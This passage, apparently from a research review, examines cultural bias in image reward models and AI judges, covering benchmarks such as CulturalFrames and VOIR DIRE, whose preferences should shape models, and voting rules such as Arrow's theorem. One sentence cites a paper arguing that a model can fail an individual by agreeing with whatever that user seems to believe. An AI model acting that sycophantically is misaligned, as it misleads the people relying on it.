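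The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 faces and scored the results with several reward models. The strength of the attractiveness edit correlated at 0.64 with PickScore's scores and at 0.68 with those of HPSv2.1, a later version of the reward model by Wu and colleagues. The correlation for ImageReward was only 0.30, possibly because its annotators had followed a rulebook that stressed fidelity. The edits relied on a dataset that labels each face as attractive or not, although people may disagree about who is attractive.

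Developers can pass on such a leaning without knowing its source. The video generator that Cai and colleagues tuned showed even more men after training with the original HPSv2 model, but training with HPSv2.1 lowered men's share from about 90% to about 61%. HPSv2.1's developers have not released its training data, so outsiders can't check what reversed the effect.

The leaning can also build up over several generations of models. Suppose a judge scores European-looking kitchens 0.1 higher than equally good Ghanaian-looking ones, and β is 0.1. By the formula for ideal tuning, one round turns even odds into 2.7 to 1 in favour of the European-looking kitchens. If the developer starts the next round from the tuned model and keeps the same judge, the odds become 7.4 to 1, then 20 to 1 after a third round. Real training is messier, and none of the experiments above sorted annotators by country.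 But a small national leaning in a judge could still have a large effect on a model's output.

### What people raised in ten countries expected to see

To test whether scorers detect cultural mistakes, researchers need judgements from people who would notice them. *CulturalFrames* (2025) provides these for India, China, Japan, Iran, South Africa, Brazil, Chile, Canada, Poland and Germany. The raters were born in the country they judged and spent most of their childhood there. They also had to live there, though the researchers relaxed this rule for China.

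The 983 prompts cover family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. Language models wrote them using an educational guide to national customs, and the researchers kept those that at least two of three local annotators approved. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Imagen 3, then produced 3,637 images. Three people from the relevant country rated each image, giving 10,911 ratings. They scored how well the image matched the prompt as 0, 0.5 or 1. If the score was below 1, the rater marked whether the image got wrong something the prompt stated, something it left unstated, or both. For example, a prompt for a Hindu wedding might not mention the sacred fire, but an Indian rater would expect to see one.

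Of all ratings, 44% fell short of full alignment. Of these failures, 50.3% involved only stated expectations, 31.2% only unstated ones and 17.9% both. The study's headline figures count the overlap in both groups, so 68% of failures involved stated expectations and 49% involved unstated ones. As shares of all ratings, rather than of failures, these figures are about 30% and 22%.

In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of comments concerned things the prompt had stated. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and raters there complained mostly about missing rituals, clothing or local settings. A scorer that only checks whether the picture shows what the prompt stated would therefore miss more of what bothers people in Japan than in Canada.

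### How well do the scorers agree with them?

The researchers compared several automatic scorers with the human ratings. The best two were VIEScore, which prompts GPT-4o to give a score and a reason, and UnifiedReward, an open reward model. The table gives rank correlations with people's ratings:

| Compared with human ratings | Match with prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.38 | 0.42 |
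| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| UnifiedReward's base model, before preference training | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Two human raters correlate at only 0.38 partly because each adds personal quirks to the view they share. If those quirks are independent and about equally large, a scorer that captured the shared view perfectly, without quirks of its own, would correlate with each rater at roughly √0.38, or 0.62. UnifiedReward's 0.31 is half that, even though it is close to the correlation between two raters.

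The scorers' explanations matched people's less closely than their scores did. Four language models compared VIEScore's explanations with the raters' comments and rated the overlap 2.19 out of 5 on average. When the researchers gave VIEScore the instructions they had written for human raters, the average rose to 2.37, and the correlation between its scores and the raters' scores for matching the prompt rose from 0.30 to 0.32.

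They also used VIEScore to test whether adding cultural details to prompts improves the images. A language model added missing details to 200 prompts that had produced poor images, and the average VIEScore rose from 7.3 to 8.4. VIEScore agrees only loosely with people from those countries, so the rise is weak evidence that they would find the new images better.

Other image studies have found similar or larger gaps. In *Culture in Action* (2025), a study of pictures of social activities, the ImageReward model's scores correlated at −0.08 with human ratings of cultural faithfulness. Two vision-language models that answered the same questions as the annotators reached 0.10 and 0.20. With the same two models, a method that lists the details a scene should contain and penalises invented or exaggerated ones reached 0.42 and 0.47.

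The gap is much smaller for ordinary image tasks. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), an AI judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.70, close to the correlations between human raters, although the judge was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text. AI judges seem to be worse at evaluating culture than at evaluating images in general.

### The case for general scorers

Some results in *CulturalFrames* suggest that a scorer can be useful without cultural training. UnifiedReward learned from varied preference data with no cultural focus, yet it scored 0.31 on judging how well images matched the prompt, compared with 0.17 for its base model. It also slightly beat the much larger GPT-4o on that measure. One likely reason is that most failures involved something stated in the prompt, so a model that gets better at checking images against prompts will catch more of them, whatever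 country the picture shows.

The image model that followed prompts best was also the same in every country. GPT-Image led with an average of 0.85 out of 1, followed by Imagen 3 at 0.79, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 0.66 and FLUX.1 [dev] at 0.63. A developer choosing between these models for their accuracy would not have needed a separate panel for each country.

That agreement has limits. Raters in six of the ten countries found the two commercial models more stereotyped than the two open ones, so the most accurate model was not always the least stereotyped. Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mainly because of a policy against showing children. The comparison covered only prompts that every model answered, so it must have left out many family scenes.

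A general scorer can therefore help to choose between models of very different quality, but tuning requires finer distinctions, because the scorer must compare several pictures by the same model that may all match the words of the prompt and differ only in a gesture or a dish. Tuning with a scorer can even make the model worse. The region score that Hall and colleagues tested, for example, would have rewarded stereotyped pictures of Africa.

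### Two groups of annotators, six AI judges

*CulturalFrames* compares scorers with people from the country shown, while VOIR DIRE, the benchmark in *Jury Duty* (June 2026), tests which group's view an AI judge's ratings match when two groups see the same picture differently. For example, people in the United States tend to think of convenience-store food as poor, but people in China often regard it as fresh and reliable. An AI judge's rating of how good such a meal looks has to reflect one view or the other.

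VOIR DIRE contains 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American subjects and half with Chinese ones. Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, answered a question about each image on a scale from 1 to 5. Six AI judges did the same, three from US companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash).

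Annotators agreed well within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12. This correlation can't be used to estimate how much Americans and Chinese people disagree about pictures in general, because the researchers chose many of the items to divide the two groups. They wrote questions that the two cultures might answer differently and discarded items that both groups rated much the same, such as a cup of instant noodles. Even in this set, both groups gave high ratings to 227 items and low ratings to 39.

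The groups were also small, and all their members were between 24 and 30 years old. The annotators knew both cultures, so they may have disagreed less than people who knew only one.

### Reluctance to give low scores

The judges' first failure was that they rarely gave low scores. Depending on the judge, only 6% to 16% of ratings were 1 or 2. Of the 213 items that the American annotators rated at 2 or below, the judges rated only 10% to 24% that low.

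This made the judges appear biased towards whichever group gave higher ratings. On Chinese images, which the Chinese annotators usually rated higher, the judges' average error was 0.94 points against the Chinese group and 1.83 against the American group. On American images, the judges were slightly closer to the Americans, with an average error of 0.87 against them and 1.10 against the Chinese group. Giving every picture a 4, which requires no knowledge of either culture, might well produce a similar pattern.

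An AI judge that rarely gives low scores would be less of a problem in training if it still ranked the pictures correctly, because tuning depends on differences between scores. But if it gives a 4 to both a convincing picture of a Chinese meal and a clumsy one, the model being trained can't learn from those scores which picture is better.

### Did the judges also lean towards one group?

The researchers argue that the judges also leaned towards the Chinese group, and that this second failure remained after the first had been partly corrected. They measured the lean on a scale where −1 is the Chinese annotators' average rating and +1 is the American annotators' average. On Chinese images, the judges averaged −0.35. A judge would get that score by rating a picture 3.35 if the Chinese group gave it 4 and the American group gave it 2.

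The researchers first tried persona prompts, which told the judge to answer as a typical American or Chinese person. The American persona moved the average to −0.20. Five of the six judges stayed on the Chinese side with either persona, while the sixth, Llama 4 Scout, crossed the middle and reached 0.13. The personas changed the scores without reproducing the group's judgements, as did the prompts in the DIVE study that told a model to rate as a particular group would.

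Next, the researchers showed the judges five pictures with human ratings before each question. The examples came from either American or Chinese annotators and showed either American or Chinese subjects. In all four combinations, the average moved further towards the Chinese group, to between −0.40 and −0.44, so it made almost no difference whose ratings the judges had seen. The judges gave more 5s than before, but no more low ratings.

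The design of the examples may partly explain this. Each set contained one picture at every rating from 1 to 5, so the American and Chinese sets had the same spread of ratings. The examples could show a judge that Americans disliked one particular dish, but not that they gave low ratings to Chinese images more often. Five examples on other subjects also reveal little about a group's taste.

The evidence that the judges separately lean toward one group is weaker than the evidence that they score generously, because the researchers never eliminated the generous scoring. Even the most effective American persona raised the share of low ratings to only 22% to 27% on items that the American raters had scored 2 or below. Judges that avoid low scores will land nearer the more generous group whether or not they also lean toward it.

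The researchers also cite how closely the judges matched each group under the best settings. The smallest error was 1.26 points against the American annotators on Chinese images, and 0.96 against the Chinese annotators on American images. But the two human groups also differed more on Chinese images, by 2.16 points compared with 1.38. As a share of that difference, the errors were 58% and 70%, so by this measure the judges were closer to the Americans. A fairer test would include an equal number of Chinese images that Americans rate more generously, and check whether the judges' scores are then closer to the Americans' scores.

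Whether an AI judge came from an American or a Chinese company made little difference. Chinese judges leaned towards the Chinese annotators by about 0.1 points more than American judges did, and this gap disappeared when the researchers compared correlations instead of errors. On Chinese images, both sets of judges were closer to the Chinese annotators. Developers therefore can't get Chinese users' views just by switching to a Chinese judge.

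The researchers repeated the test with 60 real photographs to check that the results did not depend on generated images. The two groups again disagreed, and the judges showed the same uneven pattern, though less strongly.

### Newer judges and written norms

Most other tests of recent judges use text, and they suggest that judges do best when given written criteria. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges assessed whether answers fitted a documented social norm. They agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of just over 0.7. In most disagreements the AI judges were stricter than the annotators, so judges are not lenient in every setting.

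*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) offers further evidence in favour of AI judges. On 250 cultural items from South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States and Germany, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human annotators with kappas of 0.72 and 0.77. All five are rich countries whose customs are widely described online, which probably helped. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), however, an older judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored answers about Igbo culture in Nigeria higher on average than the human annotator did on every criterion.

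AI judges do much worse when they have to notice a mistake themselves. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice written by AI. Some errors were factual, but others depended on associations. One Indonesian story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. A story set in Bangladesh put a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

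The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51 at finding the errors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. The test may have favoured the Gemini and GPT judges, because earlier Gemini and GPT models had helped propose errors for the annotators to confirm. Giving the judges a list of error types with examples improved their results.

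Written guidance cannot settle questions on which countries differ. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) asked five people in each of 12 countries whether AI systems in short scenarios had behaved badly, for example by stereotyping someone or encouraging a delusion. The majority answer was the same in every country on only one of 11 questions. Annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than those elsewhere. Some of this variation may come from the scenarios, which a language model had adapted to each country. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the AI judges, matched the local majority 67.7% of the time. The judges did best in countries where the annotators agreed with one another.

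*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) used an AI judge to score 300 images against criteria drawn up with input from the communities that use each artefact. People applying the same criteria accepted about 10% of the pictures of a mridangam, a South Indian drum, and none of those of a Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat from Kerala. Even with community input, the AI judge was unreliable on some criteria, many of which required the artefact to appear in a specific way.

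### A reward model trained on cultural judgements

Developers can train a reward model on local people's ratings instead of prompting a general judge. Chang and Chen did this in July 2026, using pairs of images from *CulturalFrames* and the Bradley-Terry formula. They adapted Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision, a small vision-language model, and gave it a fixed instruction to consider family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. They also gave the scoring component access to the early image data, where small details such as utensils are easier to find.

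| Scorer | Pairs ranked as people ranked them |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.60% |
| PickScore | 67.96% |
| GPT-4o | 72.54% |
| VQAScore | 76.83% |
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.49% |

The new model has an advantage over the others because it trained on the same kind of pairs. Chang and Chen set aside about 15% of their 3,323 pairs, or roughly 500, for the final test. Several pairs can come from one prompt, and the researchers don't report keeping each prompt's pairs together when they split the data. If they didn't, the model may have seen some of the test images in training.

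The reward model does avoid one problem with merged rewards. The prompts usually name a country or a tradition, and only people from that country rated the images, so an Iranian's view of a Brazilian dinner never enters the score. One image model generated a picture of feijoada, a Brazilian bean stew, with what looked like green peas. A Brazilian rater objected, and the reward model scored the picture lower than the competing image (0.87 compared with 1.38).

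To reduce noise, Chang and Chen removed about 9% of the pairs before training because people's scores for the two images were too close. They explain that such pairs often reflect ambiguous preferences or similar images. Removing them may also have hidden some disagreement within countries, but the effect on the headline result is probably small. If the model had done no better than chance on the missing pairs, its accuracy would have been about 80.5%.

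Which pairs the filter removes may matter more than how many. Suppose three raters in Iran give one picture of a family prayer 5, 5 and 2, and another 4, 4 and 4. Both average 4, so a filter based on averages would drop the pair, just as it would drop two nearly identical pictures that everyone rated 4. But the rater who gave the 2 saw something seriously wrong. That person might belong to a religious minority or have been the only one to notice a mistake. The reward model must then score such pictures using what it learned from clearer cases, as with the filter used for HPSv3.

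Chang and Chen acknowledge that their results may not extend to subtle or disputed cases. They also haven't used the model to tune an image generator, so it is unknown whether tuning on its scores would produce pictures that people in these ten countries find more accurate.

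## Whose preferences should a multimodal model reflect?

When annotators in one country supply the judgements for a model that people everywhere use, four things can go wrong. The most obvious is that the model works less well for some users than for others, such as for a caterer in Kumasi than for a baker in Boston. The caterer might ask for a picture of banku, a Ghanaian dish made from fermented dough, and get a picture of a bank.

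Misrepresentation harms the people depicted, whether or not they use the model. A travel agency in Berlin may be happy with a generated image of an African village that people in such villages would find insulting, so customer satisfaction is not evidence that a model represents people well.

Loss of variety affects everyone, including the people whose judgements trained the model. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious or secular ones. They then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression. They matched only 41% of people's preferences, and many Americans were among those they failed to match.

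The last problem is that a model can impose values on people without their consent, even when its pictures are good. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few developers write the rules and usually fewer than 100 people give feedback under them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that building a single moral doctrine into AI would impose it on people who reasonably disagree, even if the doctrine were true. Better data can improve how well a model serves people without giving them a say in its values, and even a fair vote can approve a picture that misrepresents a minority.

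### Five answers

A developer could weight users' preferences by how much they use the model. Users know what they wanted and have to live with the result, and counting them would stop 50 contractors from standing in for millions of people. But use depends on income, internet access and how well the model already works. If the model draws Ghanaian food badly, Ghanaians will use it less, and their preferences will then count for less. The developer could instead estimate how many people would use a model that served them well, though this would still leave out people who appear in the pictures but would never use the model.

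Counting all people equally avoids that problem. Gabriel starts from the premise that people are free and equal, and expects advanced AI to be hard to divide up by country, much as the internet has been. But most people know little about most of the places a model draws, and large populations would outvote small ones on pictures of the smaller groups' own homes.

A defender of equality can reply that people should have an equal say over the rules rather than over every picture. Gabriel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be Ghanaian would probably not let the rest of the world decide how a model depicts Ghanaian homes. But this agreement is hypothetical, so it can test whether principles are fair but cannot replace asking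 people.

The people an image depicts have a more direct claim. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) bases this claim on their expertise and their stake in how others see them. The researchers held workshops with 37 people in three South Asian countries. They argue that most tests check only what is visible in a picture, such as whether a garment is present, and miss what the garment signals to people who know it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* adds that good representation also depends on how a community would like to appear.

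That last point is also the weakest part of the position, because people may want to look richer or more united than they are. A government could claim to speak for a nation and object to pictures of its slums or protests. The best reply is that the judgement of the people depicted should count on whether a picture is accurate or demeaning, but should not decide whether anyone may draw the subject.

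Some researchers would let a model follow the preferences of each user's community, or of each individual user. Others would hold every model to a shared standard, whatever its users prefer. Each approach has its own literature.

### The case for and against personalisation

An ordinary language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues define a personalised model as one whose prediction also depends on the user:

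P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)

Here wₜ is the next word and Uᵢ is the information about user i. A text-to-image model's output could likewise depend on both the prompt and the user. Today's shared defaults have been compared to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build best.

WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, gave priority to Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A personalised model would not need a single default wedding. It could give users more control, and people whose dialect, religion or taste differs from the average could benefit most.

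Personalisation could place the greatest burden on users whom the defaults suit badly, since they would have to do the most unpaid correcting. A model that guesses someone's values from their location or from similar users puts them in a category they did not choose. Personalisation also requires personal data, and it can narrow what each person sees until groups of users have little in common. A user who likes a stereotyped picture may also post it where the people it depicts will see it.

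Kirk and colleagues therefore propose personalisation within bounds. The law sets the outer limit, for example by banning child abuse material. Each company adds its own restrictions within the law, and users can adapt the model within both. This structure is sensible, but it does not settle whose preferences should set a company's limits. Kirk and colleagues expect companies to differ, with one allowing "anti-woke" jokes, for instance, and another forbidding them.

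Adapting a model to communities instead of individuals would need less personal data. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, compare this to friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. Developers could group people by country in advance, or collect their feedback first and then group those with similar preferences. But this doesn't work when everyone has to get the same picture, as when a government illustrates a leaflet for the whole country.

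### The case for a shared standard

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that matching people's preferences is the wrong goal. They want AI to be as competent as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, they say, a model should adapt its language, manners and assumptions to its users and respect differences such as how much weight people give to family and to individual choice.

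Their main argument is that preferences can be prejudiced or harmful even when a majority holds them. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary to raise a child properly, and that around 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. They argue that a system representing every group's usual view of women or outsiders would let users choose among biases rather than remove them.

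One objection is that whoever writes the standard also comes from a particular culture. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents shared five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what the principles meant, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part of it can be checked against something other than popularity, as accuracy can be checked against reality.

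This works well for accuracy but less well for moral questions. By Kazeev and Phan's own count, hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A cheerful picture of a father smacking his son could be accurate, honest and lawful in any of them. Medical evidence that smacking harms children matters a great deal, but only to people who already put the child's welfare first.

Human rights address such cases more directly. Gabriel suggests they could form an "overlapping consensus", Rawls's term for principles that people accept for different reasons, and points to justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But rights mainly govern how states treat people, so it is unclear what they require of an image generator. Protection from violence has wide support but gives little guidance on most pictures, and the broader rights that would give more guidance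 have less support.

A company can also publish its own policy, which lets people see what they are objecting to but does not by itself make the policy fair. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor and the reasons for it, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment aims to build models that can represent or follow differing values instead of one average. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways to do this. They use language models as their example but expect the definitions to apply to other systems.

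| Kind | What the model does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | Treating weak answers as equal to strong ones |
| Steerable | Follows a perspective that someone specifies | Reducing a group to a stereotype |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Repeating harmful views in proportion to their popularity |

Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both personalisation and adaptation to a culture as steerable pluralism.

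Suppose 20% of people in a country would draw a house with a thatched roof and 80% would draw one with a metal roof. A distributional model would draw thatched roofs in 20% of its pictures, so a set of four pictures would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of including at least one. An Overton model would include a thatched roof in every set, and a steerable model would draw one whenever the user asked for it.

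These kinds of pluralism describe how a model can handle several views, but not whose views to include. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general system such as ChatGPT. For images, developers must also choose whether a model should reflect the houses people would draw or the houses that exist. The two may differ, so a model that perfectly matched the distribution of houses people would draw could still mislead users about real houses.

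*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent a population well overall and still fail an individual user by agreeing with whatever that user seems to believe. A model can mention in text that other people disagree, but a single picture of a house doesn't convey this.

### A house in Ghana

Suppose someone asks for "a house in Ghana", and the model can draw either a thatched mud house or a cement-block house with a metal roof, both of which exist there. In the test by Hall and colleagues, people outside Africa often accepted rural scenes with basic buildings as typical of the continent. To see what each answer implies, take some invented figures: 70% of people elsewhere and 20% of people in Ghana choose the thatched house as more typical, and 5% of the model's users live in Ghana.

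| Whose judgement counts | Share choosing thatch | Default picture |
|---|---|---|
| Users, in proportion to use | 67.5% | Thatched house |
| All people equally | 69.8% | Thatched house |
| People in Ghana | 20% | Cement-block house |
| Each user's own community | 70% abroad, 20% in Ghana | Thatched abroad, cement-block in Ghana |
| A standard of accuracy | No vote | Depends on which houses are common |

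Giving everyone in the world an equal vote leaves Ghana's residents with the least influence, because they make up only about 0.4% of the world's population. If the model instead follows the preferences of each user's community, Ghanaians get a picture they recognise, but everyone else still gets the stereotype.

What houses in Ghana look like is a question of fact, so people abroad are guessing, not defending a competing interest. Conitzer and colleagues point out that voting can help settle facts, but this works only if voters tend to be right. If five people independently have a 60% chance of being right, their majority will be right about 68% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time, or about 2% of the time with 101 people. People who learned about Ghana from the same few films may well be in this position, and their mistakes would not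 be independent either. Asking more of them would make the answer look more certain without making it more accurate.

Giving every evaluator an equal vote is therefore a poor rule for this question. Conitzer and colleagues allow that developers might give more weight to experienced evaluators, although democratic elections don't weight votes this way. Most users abroad would probably accept the extra weight. Gabriel distinguishes the preferences people reveal from those they would have if they were informed and rational. A teacher in Oslo who accepts the image of the thatched house presumably wants her class to see an ordinary Ghanaian home, and would choose differently if she knew what one looked like.

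Residents can be wrong too. Someone from Accra may know little about villages in the north, and some people may prefer to see newer houses than most families have. Gabriel also describes adaptive preferences, where people with few opportunities may learn to expect little. By analogy, people who have only seen their country drawn as poor may stop objecting to such images. Housing statistics would help check all these judgements.

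The check has to cover many pictures. If 10% of a country's homes had thatched roofs but 70% of the model's pictures of homes there showed them, each picture could be accurate while the set as a whole badly misrepresented the country. An annotator who sees one picture at a time cannot notice this.

On questions of taste, however, the user should choose. If both pictures show ordinary Ghanaian houses and the user wants the more attractive one, there is no correct answer that residents would know better than anyone else, and taste varies far more between individuals than between national averages. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found a similar difference in what people want from language models. Participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little disagreement. They rated the importance of reflecting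 their own values at 54 on average, and their ratings varied widely.

A prompt for just "a house" doesn't specify a group of people whose view could take priority. Kazeev and Phan would let the model infer the missing context from the user's language or location, but would prefer that it ask the user. Asking is better for a Ghanaian in Berlin, because a model that relied on location would generate a German house.

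### A dispute over harm

Suppose a user asks for a cartoon mocking members of a religious minority at prayer. The minority makes up 5% of the population and of the model's users. Among them, 80% call the picture harmful, compared with 10% of everyone else, so 13.5% of people overall do. The model would draw the cartoon under majority rule, whether the developer counted the views of its users or of the whole population. It would also draw the cartoon if it followed only the user's preferences, since the user asked for it and the harm falls on others. It would refuse if it followed the preferences of the people depicted, or a standard that forbids demeaning people for their religion.

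A rule that protects minorities by blocking any picture to which at least 10% of people object would block the cartoon, but it would also let any tenth of the population block a picture of two men getting married. Gabriel warns that people have preferences about how others live, including about their sexuality, and that counting these automatically can restrict other people's freedom. Far more than a tenth of people could object. Kazeev and Phan cite reports that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity, and estimate that well over two billion adults live in countries where majorities reject homosexuality.

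Deferring to the people depicted does not settle the question either, because the developer must first decide who they are. If an image shows a same-sex wedding in a country where most people disapprove of such weddings, the "depicted community" could be the nation or its gay minority, and the two would give opposite answers.

The cartoon mocks people for who they are, while the wedding picture shows people living their own lives and offends people who think they shouldn't live that way. We can tell these cases apart from people's reasons for objecting, but not from the number of objections. Rastogi and colleagues collected 5,372 written comments for their safety dataset and let raters answer "unsure" if they did not understand a cultural reference.

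The most defensible way to judge harm is to publish a standard that defines what counts as an injury, and to have the people affected explain whether a particular picture causes one. Their evidence should carry more weight than that of people who don't understand the picture. The standard is still needed to prevent a group from banning pictures merely because it disapproves of someone else.

Some disputes would remain. Many believers consider any picture of their prophet, even a respectful one, a serious wrong, while others see a ban as an attack on free expression. A company with users in both Jakarta and Paris has no neutral option. Different rules in different countries might reduce the conflict, but people would still share the pictures across borders. Where the law requires a model to leave something out, Kazeev and Phan recommend reading the law as narrowly as possible and telling the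 user about the restriction. They object more strongly to laws that would make a model state something false.

Some requests are unacceptable no matter whose values the model matches. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) makes this point through satire. Its imaginary company turns people into food and uses pluralistic alignment to choose the victims according to each community's values. Customers can select settings such as "Dignity-First", and the company reports better agreement with local preferences, but the service remains unacceptable however much its ratings improve.

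The same applies when a user asks for a sexual edit to a photograph of a real woman. Even a perfectly representative panel that agreed on the best edit would have no right to consent on her behalf. When a picture shows a real person, that person's preference matters more than the preferences of any group they belong to.

### Groups and the people in them

A setting called "Indian values" would suit many Indians badly. Zhang and colleagues studied five countries, and in every one, substantial numbers of people preferred each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with security or self-expression. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by a broad label can hide differences among the people it is meant to represent, and suggest considering several attributes together. Kirk and colleagues let PRISM's participants describe their values in their own words for a similar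 reason.

Ignoring groups can also hide what their members think. The young Black raters in the study by Rastogi and colleagues agreed with one another more than with outsiders, and an overall average would not have shown this. Group labels help find problems that an average misses, but they are much less reliable for predicting what a particular person wants. A developer who learns that many Ghanaians dislike a picture should fix the picture, without assuming that the next Ghanaian user will share their taste.

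### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

Even if everyone agreed on who should judge, someone would have to combine the judgements. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has limits. When a finite group of at least two people ranks three or more options, no rule for turning their rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible set of individual rankings.
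- The collective ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

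Practical voting rules usually violate independence, including the Borda count, which ordinary reward models approximate. This is why adding a third picture could change the winner in the earlier family dinner example.

An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose 23 annotators rank three pictures of a house, A, B and C:

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
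| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three voting methods choose three different pictures from the same 23 people's rankings. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. An instant run-off removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. In direct comparisons, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory, A's over B, so B wins.

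Developers get another result if they keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this practice leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat. Here each picture beats one rival, so all three tie. They also note that the Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate. The Borda count may therefore work well for choosing a picture for a government leaflet, but it could favour dull images when the aim is to make art.

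Some rules are still better than others, and fair collective decisions are still possible. With only two options, majority rule meets Arrow's conditions. It can also work with more options if people's preferences follow a simple pattern. For example, each person might have an ideal level of colourfulness and like a picture less the further it is from that level. The median person's ideal would then beat any other level in a direct vote. Conitzer and colleagues add that taking the median of people's ratings removes the incentive to exaggerate.

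Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so it does not rule out methods that use strength of preference, provided that ratings mean the same thing to everyone. This condition is hard to meet, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's slider ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are. The theorem also does not prevent a developer from showing several pictures, choosing one at random or giving different users different ones.

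Some researchers draw the stronger conclusion that no single system can be fairly aligned with several stakeholders. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) refers to a separate argument by its authors for this view. Arrow's theorem alone does not establish it, because fairness need not require all of Arrow's conditions. Independence in particular is hard to defend as a matter of justice.

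*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a problem that would exist even with only one annotator. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A picture of a flooded village may have to leave out some of the truth about people's suffering to protect their dignity, or compromise their dignity to show the truth. If Berlin was right, no amount of preference data will reveal the correct weights for truth and dignity. A reward model still has to score the picture, and its designers should say openly which value they put first.

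## How can preference data be collected and used for several populations?

A developer who wants a model to serve people in Ghana, Brazil and India has to recruit people there, show them pictures that bring out their preferences, and record who chose what. The developer then has to train on those records without averaging away the differences between populations. Mistakes in collecting the data are the hardest to repair, because no training method can recover preferences that the developer didn't collect.

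### Choosing the people

Open recruitment, which Pick-a-Pic used, is the cheapest approach. But volunteers select themselves, and recruiting more of them does not correct the resulting bias. If a population is evenly split between two styles and fans of one style are twice as likely to sign up, about 67% of the volunteers will prefer that style, whether there are 300 or 300,000.

A census-like sample matches a country's population on traits such as age and education. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people recruited by the polling company YouGov, 3,000 in each of five countries, matched on age, gender, education and region. Such samples estimate national averages well but contain few members of small groups. Recruiting equal-sized groups, as the DIVE researchers did, solves that problem. Researchers can still estimate the national average by weighting each group by its share of the population.

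The table compares the two designs for a sample of 1,000 people in a country with a 5% minority, assuming opinion is evenly split within each group. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share.

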